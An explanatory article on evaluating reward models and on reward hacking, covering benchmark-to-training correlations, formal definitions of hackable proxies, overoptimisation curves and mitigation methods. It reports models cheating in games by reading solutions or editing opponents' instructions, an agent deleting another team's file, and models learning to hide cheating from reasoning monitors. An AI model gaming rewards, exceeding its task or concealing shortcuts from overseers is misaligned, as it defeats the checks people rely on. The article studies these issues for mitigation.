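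The two models differed in the reasons behind their correct choices. In one of the paper's examples, someone's presentation has gone badly, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it uses bullet points. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, checked the reasons against reference explanations it had written itself. Depending on the benchmark, it rated the reasons unsound for 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 20% to 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

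Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues used for training, ordinary accuracy had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the policy. Counting only correct choices with sound reasons raised the correlations to between 0.92 and 0.96. RRM-32B has a large effect on this comparison. When it is excluded, the published scores of the other six reward models give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. In this small sample, ordinary accuracy was a fair guide to policy quality for the reward models that worked, but it did not predict that RRM-32B would fail.

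### A test of personal preferences

A benchmark might better predict the results of training if it tested the particular quality the team wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with 2,830 questions from users who each had their own requirements. A language model wrote one response that met the user's requirements and one that avoided them, and human raters confirmed that both were good in other respects. No reward model chose correctly more than 76% of the time in any subject area. In this main test, the reward models saw neither the user's history nor the requirements, so they could do better than chance only where a user wanted what most people want.

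Ma and colleagues then ranked six reward models by benchmark accuracy and by the results they produced, and compared the rankings with those from two earlier tests. The table shows the rank correlations:

| Benchmark | Correlation with training results | Correlation with best-of-16 results |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.03 | 0.09 |

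Ma and colleagues describe the correlation of 0.37 as strong, but about a quarter of random rankings of six reward models would produce a correlation at least that high. The reward model with the lowest accuracy in every subject area produced the second-best policy. Ma and colleagues point out that they measured each accuracy precisely, using hundreds of questions, but this doesn't make up for having so few reward models. The policy was also very small, at 0.5 billion parameters.

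The results show that training is riskier than selection. All six reward models improved the policy's results in best-of-16 selection, but two of the six policies trained with them scored below the untrained policy on average. Selection can choose only from responses the policy already writes, while training can lead the policy to write new ones. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that late in training, a policy's rating from its own reward model can rise while an independent rating falls.

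### Reward errors that help

Ranking accuracy treats all errors as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that some errors do no harm in training and that others speed it up. They study a simplified policy that keeps a number for each response, its logit, and converts these numbers into probabilities. If the responses are unrelated to each other, training changes the logit of response y at the rate

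π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the response's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's average reward. A response therefore gains only if its reward is above average, and common responses change faster than rare ones.

Two kinds of error are usually harmless. If a bad response gets too high a reward but is still below average, training discourages it anyway. An error on a response that the policy almost never produces, such as the garbled text in the first example, also has little effect.

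A reward model's error can help when it keeps the policy from converging on a mediocre response. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and many bad ones have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The best response's logit grows at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the mediocre one's at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.28, over 17 times as fast. Soon the policy gives the mediocre response almost every time. The best response is then even rarer and its reward is only slightly above average, so its logit grows hundreds of times more slowly than at the start.

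If the reward model instead wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average reward falls to −0.98, leaving the mediocre response slightly below average. Only the best response is above average, so the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

The same mechanism can make a correct ranking harmful. If a common bad response gets a reward of 0.8 and the best response gets 1, a ranking test would show no error, but training could still stall on the bad response.

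Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half marks for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. If only responses that followed both were rewarded, the model could learn both. The two schemes worked about equally well when the instructions were similarly easy. The theory covers only a single prompt with exact gradients, and the stalling result assumes that the responses are unrelated. If the mediocre and best responses are similar, learning one can help the model learn the other.

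### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues use this analysis to derive a harm-aware accuracy, which does not count some wrong rankings as errors. An item is correct if every worse response scores below either the preferred response or the policy's average reward for that prompt. If the average is 0.5 and the preferred response scores 0.2, a worse response scoring 0.4 is an error only under ordinary accuracy, while one scoring 0.7 is an error under both measures.

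The measure can rate a reward model too highly. In the first case, training would discourage the preferred response as well, which is harmful if the policy has no better response. The measure also requires sample responses from the policy, so a reward model no longer has one score that applies to every team. This drawback is acceptable because the evidence from RewardBench 2 shows that the same reward model can work well with one policy and fail with another.

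To test harm-aware accuracy, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times each. They used a separate reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted improvement in this stand-in reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Giving less weight to responses that the policy rarely writes didn't consistently help. Accuracy on the training prompts predicted improvement much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did, which suggests that the choice of test items matters as well as how accuracy is calculated.

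### Testing reward models like evaluation metrics

Researchers in machine translation and summarisation have long scored text with automatic metrics, and have tested those metrics against human judgement. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models do the same job and should meet the same standards. In one comparison, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. The metric did worse than GPT-4o on translations into English, so the comparison shows that older metrics are worth including as a baseline, but not that they should replace reward models.

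One of these standards is calibration, meaning that the probabilities a reward model assigns match how often it is right. If the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 90% probability that one response is better, that response should be better in about 90% of such cases. Two reward models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in calibration. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested reward models on RewardBench 2 and found that the well-calibrated ones tended to be accurate too, but not always, so calibration needs a separate check.

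Gehrmann also questions averaging across categories, citing evidence that a reward model's worst results predict training outcomes better than its average does. The highest-scoring reward model in Malik and colleagues' results averages 84.1 but scores only 66.3 on precise instructions. A policy trained on many kinds of prompt could exploit that weakness, which isn't visible in the average.

Training and evaluation can share standards without using the same reward model. If a team evaluates its policy with the reward model it used for training, the evaluation will contain the same errors that the policy learned to exploit.

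### What a score can justify

A high benchmark score is a good reason to use a reward model for best-of-n selection on similar tasks. For training, a high score justifies shortlisting a reward model, and a very low score is usually a reason to leave it out. The evidence doesn't support picking one reward model over another because it scores a few points higher, or assuming that a high-scoring model is safe to optimise against.

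A team can narrow its shortlist of reward models by collecting its own policy's responses to its own training prompts and asking people to rank them. It can then measure each reward model's accuracy on those responses and check whether the rewards vary enough for the policy to learn from. Short training runs with the remaining candidates would then test the behaviour directly, with people or a separate model judging the results. The team should also collect and rank new responses as training continues, because the policy may soon write responses unlike those in the first sample.

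## Why can a reward that passes its checks still be exploited?

People check a reward on existing behaviour, but training then searches for behaviour that earns more reward. In 2016, Clark and Amodei described an agent that played a boat-racing game by circling to collect power-ups instead of following the track. A check on ordinary races could easily have missed this fault, because a boat heading for the finish rarely circles. A reward model's benchmark accuracy has the same limitation, since it covers only responses already collected.

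### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If the first reward is the proxy and the second is the intended one, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the intended return. A tie under either reward doesn't count.

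Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may use any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy reward and the intended reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A proxy that gives every policy the same return is safe only because it gives the agent no guidance, so to be unhackable, a useful proxy has to rank all policies exactly as the intended reward does.

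Almost any error in the weights breaks this condition. Suppose the delivery robot's learned collision weight is 19 instead of 20. The careful route still returns 6 and staying at the depot still returns 0, but the short cut returns −11 instead of −12. If the robot takes the careful route 65% of the time and the short cut 35% of the time, its expected return is 0.05 under the learned reward and −0.3 under the intended one. This mix is therefore better than staying at the depot under the learned reward, but worse under the intended one.

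Such reversals do little damage in this example, though. With a weight of 19, none lowers the true return by more than about 0.35, while the best and worst policies differ by 18. The theorem proves that a reversal exists, but not that it is large or that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it also counts harmless reversals, such as when a dishwashing robot could earn a low proxy return by solving climate change instead of washing dishes.

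### Why small errors are enough

The proof relies on visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's expected return is the sum of its visit counts multiplied by the rewards:

J(π) = Σ F(s,a) × R(s,a)

Each policy is therefore a point in a space with one axis for each state-action pair, and each reward is a direction in that space. A policy's return under a reward measures how far its point lies in that direction.

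If one reward points north and the other points 10 degrees east of north, someone who walks 5 degrees north of due west makes a little progress by the first reward and loses a little by the second. Such a path exists whenever the two directions differ. An agent that can adjust its policy slightly in every direction can therefore increase the first reward while decreasing the second.

Restricting the agent to good policies doesn't help. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy return, and for the set of all nearly deterministic policies, because both sets leave room for small adjustments to a policy in every direction.

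A finite list of policies is different because it has gaps between its points. One can rotate a reward's direction until two policies tie, and stop before any pair reverses order. Skalse and colleagues conclude that every finite list has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the intended reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition needed for their proof, that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies in one order, reverse that order or make them all equal.

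The 2022 paper illustrates the finite case with a cleaning robot. The intended reward is 1 for each of three rooms cleaned: the attic, bedroom and kitchen. If the robot can only choose which rooms to clean, a proxy that ignores the kitchen is unhackable, but a proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. If the robot can also choose at random, the first proxy becomes hackable too. It ranks cleaning only the attic half the time, which earns 0.5 under both rewards, above cleaning only the kitchen, which earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the intended reward.

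A team choosing between a few finished policies can therefore test each one, but this isn't possible when training a neural network, which searches a continuous set of policies. Even with a perfect reward, a policy trained in a simulator can exploit the simulator's errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar theorem for errors in the transition function, where one policy looks better than another in the simulator but does worse in reality. For these errors, a safe approximation may not exist even when the set of policies is finite.

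### A correlation that breaks during training

Because Skalse and colleagues' definition makes nearly every proxy hackable, it can't separate a sensible proxy from a terrible one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start instead from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. Their definition has two parts:

1. The proxy and intended rewards have a positive correlation, r, over the states and actions that the base policy visits.
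2. The proxy is hackable if a policy that is optimal for it earns a lower intended return than the base policy does.

Laidlaw and colleagues used a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers, and the intended reward is a short total commute. Average speed is a reasonable proxy, because under ordinary driving faster traffic means shorter commutes. When the cars were trained to maximise average speed, they blocked the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp for good, so data on ordinary driving provides very little evidence of how the proxy scores this behaviour.

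A high correlation can hide such a fault. Suppose the proxy and intended rewards are identical, with a standard deviation of 1, except for one behaviour that the base policy produces once in 10,000 steps. The proxy gives it 10 and the intended reward gives it −10. The correlation is still 0.98, and a check of 1,000 random steps would miss the behaviour about nine times in ten. But a policy trained on the proxy would produce it as often as possible.

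### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured this effect for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. They tracked both rewards as each policy moved away from its starting point, measuring the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the log ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the original, averaged over the new policy's responses.

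For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward follows the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at a gain of 1.79 when d is about 4.5. At d = 9 the gain has fallen to 1.09, and beyond d = 12.2 the policy is worse than it was before training. The proxy reward gives no sign of the peak.

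Larger policies started out better and gained less from training, but they overoptimised by about the same amount. Adding a penalty on the KL divergence from the initial policy raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward at that divergence. The penalty can still limit how far a policy moves from its starting point.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in direct preference optimisation and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure their results. The curve fitted those results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting the training objective for length didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that removing one known bias leaves others to exploit.

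### How often current models cheat

Researchers used to look for reward hacking mainly by reading transcripts or asking another language model to read them. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, instead plant opportunities to cheat, so that software can detect with certainty when a model uses one. They give the model a text game, such as Wordle or Battleship, and a simulated file system. The files may contain the solution, source code with a bug in the rules, or the opponent's private instructions, which the model may be able to read or edit. The software records a hack whenever the model takes one of these opportunities.

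They tested 12 models on 21 games. The average share of runs with at least one hack ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%, but a model's rate depended heavily on the opportunity:

| Model | Read the solution | Used the bug | Read opponent's instructions | Edited opponent's instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
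| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |

The figures for the bug come from only 25 runs per model, so small differences mean little. The differences between columns are much larger, so it is risky to infer from one kind of test that a model won't cheat in another.

In separate experiments with five models, harder games generally led to more hacking. Forbidding hacking reduced the rate but did not eliminate it. A model that had hacked once in a series of games almost always hacked again. Some of the recorded hacks may be innocent, because the standard instructions didn't forbid opening other files and a model might read one while exploring. The rates under an explicit ban are better evidence of deliberate cheating.

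Newer models vary even more in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It lists the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

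The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). CyberScoop reported that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and that the researchers attribute the cheating to training and alignment methods. Google's models varied widely in their tendency to cheat, which fits that explanation but doesn't identify which methods matter.

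All these tests measure what finished models do, so a low rate doesn't establish that the reward behind a model was right. A reward can also teach a model to hide its shortcuts. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) found that when training penalised signs of cheating in a model's written reasoning, the model could learn to cheat without mentioning it. In that case, the penalty made the reasoning look better to a monitor more than it improved the model's behaviour.

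### Does finite evaluation make hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that no evaluation system can prevent hacking entirely. Their main argument has four premises:

1. The quality of a task's output has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and honest sourcing.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has.
3. The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
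4. The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide between the dimensions.

They add a model of how the agent divides its effort. If wᵢ is how much the designers value dimension i and rᵢ is its weight in the evaluation, the agent acts as if its own weight were

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension the evaluation covers, and
(1 − λ)wᵢ for one it doesn't.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent follows the evaluation instead of the designers' goals. Extra effort on any dimension brings diminishing returns. The agent therefore puts too little effort into the dimensions that nobody evaluates.

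For example, suppose the designers value accuracy and sourcing equally, the evaluation covers only accuracy, and λ is 0.5. The agent's weights are then 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for sourcing. If the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent has 10 units of effort, the ideal is 5 units on each, for a total quality of 4.47. The agent spends 8 on accuracy and 2 on sourcing, for a total of 4.24. Holmström and Milgrom showed the same effect in 1991 for workers, who shift effort towards the tasks their employers can measure, and Wang and Huang present their result as an application of that work.

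Few people would dispute that quality has several dimensions or that training changes behaviour. The premise that effort is limited is easier to dispute, because one piece of work can serve two purposes. For example, an agent that checks its sources to get facts right also improves its sourcing. Wang and Huang accept that this overlap reduces the distortion, but point out that some remains unless every unmeasured quality depends completely on measured ones.

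The premise that evaluation covers too few dimensions is the hardest to assess. Wang and Huang count any single score as covering one dimension, however much information went into it. But the designers' own objective in their model is also a single number, a weighted sum of all the dimensions, and a score equal to that sum would cause no distortion. To avoid distortion, every quality must affect the score by the right amount, which is the familiar problem of getting the reward right. No real reward is likely to do this perfectly, but that doesn't follow from the reward being a single score.

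The conclusion is also weaker than the word "hacking" suggests, because it compares the agent with an ideal one. Suppose that before training the agent spent 1 unit on accuracy and 9 on sourcing, for a total quality of 4. Training raised the total to 4.24, so this is not hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

Wang and Huang then add a fifth premise, that each useful combination of two tools creates a new dimension of quality. If every pair is useful, an agent with 10 tools has at least 55 dimensions and one with 100 tools has at least 5,050. An evaluation budget of five dimensions per tool would cover 91% of the first agent's dimensions and 10% of the second's. They conclude that hacking gets worse without limit as agents gain tools.

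Their model doesn't support that conclusion, although falling coverage is a plausible worry. In the example above, covering half of the dimensions lowers quality by 5.1% from the ideal. If there are many equally important dimensions and the evaluation covers only 1% of them, the loss is 0.5%. With no coverage the loss is zero, because the agent then follows the designers' goals alone. This odd result depends on the model's assumption that the agent's attachment to those goals never changes. Real agents may well behave differently, so the claim about tools needs experimental evidence. A suitable experiment, suggested by Wang and Huang, would give the same AI model more tools and measure the qualities that its reward leaves out.

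### Repeating the checks on the new policy

Even if some distortion is inevitable, a team can catch it while it is still small by repeating its checks during training. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the overoptimisation curve peaks at d = 4.5. A team that stops at d = 6 loses only 5% of the peak gain, but if it doesn't check again until d = 9, it loses 39%.

The decline can also be sudden. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the proxy and true returns rose together until the true return collapsed. A team should therefore keep earlier versions of the policy so it can go back to one from before the collapse.

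Fresh labels are most useful when they cover the new policy's output. In the invented example, the exploit appeared once in 10,000 steps before training. Once a partly trained policy uses it in half its steps, a sample of ten steps will almost certainly include it. Adding those steps and the expert's judgements of them to the training data can correct the reward where the policy has begun to exploit it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a theorem that supports this approach. Under its assumptions, the best policy for a repaired reward earns at least as high a true return as the reference policy.

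This works only if the expert recognises the exploit. Skalse and colleagues cite a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the reward model. A second camera would have helped much more than additional labels from the same one. IR³ had a similar limitation, because it could flag the features involved in a fault only after someone supplied examples of that fault.

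*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds that a reward model and a policy that keep adapting to each other can come to share blind spots. Some labels should therefore come from people or tests not involved in training.

### Limiting how far training goes

Another response is to keep the policy close to behaviour on which the reward is reliable. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound on the result. Let p be the rise in proxy return over the base policy, in standard deviations of the proxy reward. The rise in intended return, in its own standard deviations, is at least

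(p − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how much more often the new policy visits states and actions that were rare under the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8. If early training gives p = 1 and χ² = 1.5, the intended return has risen by at least 0.33. If further training gives p = 1.5 and χ² = 9, the bound falls to −0.38, so it no longer guarantees that the intended return has risen, even though the proxy return has.

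Language-model training usually penalises KL divergence instead of χ², and KL increases much less when a rare behaviour becomes common. If a behaviour rises from 1% of the total to 50%, χ² is about 24 and KL is 1.6. If it rises from 0.01% to 50%, χ² is about 2,500, but KL is only 3.9.

The penalty's effect also depends on whether it applies to actions or to the states they lead to. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, yet the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the states visited prevented this. For a language model that gives a single response, the two penalties are equivalent, but they can differ for an agent that takes many steps.

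Laidlaw and colleagues compared several penalties on tasks with a known true reward. The table gives the true return, where higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
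| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |

In every task, training on the proxy alone was worse than not training, but training with the best penalty was better. The best penalty achieved over 80% of the possible improvement in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 21% in the pandemic task, where the proxy left out the political damage caused by decisions.

These results are optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty. A team without the true reward would have to estimate r from expert judgements and could easily overestimate it. For the language model, the "true" reward was a larger reward model. The researchers didn't train a policy on it directly because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

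### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

A team can also admit that it doesn't know the intended reward and train a policy to do well under many candidates. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. Their method looks for the policy whose return is highest under the worst of these rewards. With the same symbols as before, that worst case is

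rp − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²).

For the two stages of training above, this gives 0.38 and −0.36, while Laidlaw and colleagues' bound gives 0.33 and −0.38. The new value is never lower than their bound because it is the exact worst case. A second version of the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so it can report the weights of the worst reward. These weights show designers which errors would do the most damage.

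In tests on the same kinds of task, both versions had better worst-case returns than the earlier method and competitive true returns. The worst-case result is unsurprising because the new method maximises worst-case return. The version with known features lost some of its advantage when the true reward included a feature missing from its set. The method also requires choosing r. The researchers chose the value with the best worst-case return, which ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

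States that the base policy never visits are the hardest cases because the correlation places no limit on the reward there. The worst case is therefore infinitely bad, and the method should avoid these states entirely. In practice, a neural network has to estimate which states are new, and Liu and colleagues found that policies still entered some of them, though less often when the network had more training. Their evaluation excluded the trajectories that entered these states and reported their frequency separately. An undiscovered exploit is most likely to be in those trajectories, so an expert should look at them first.
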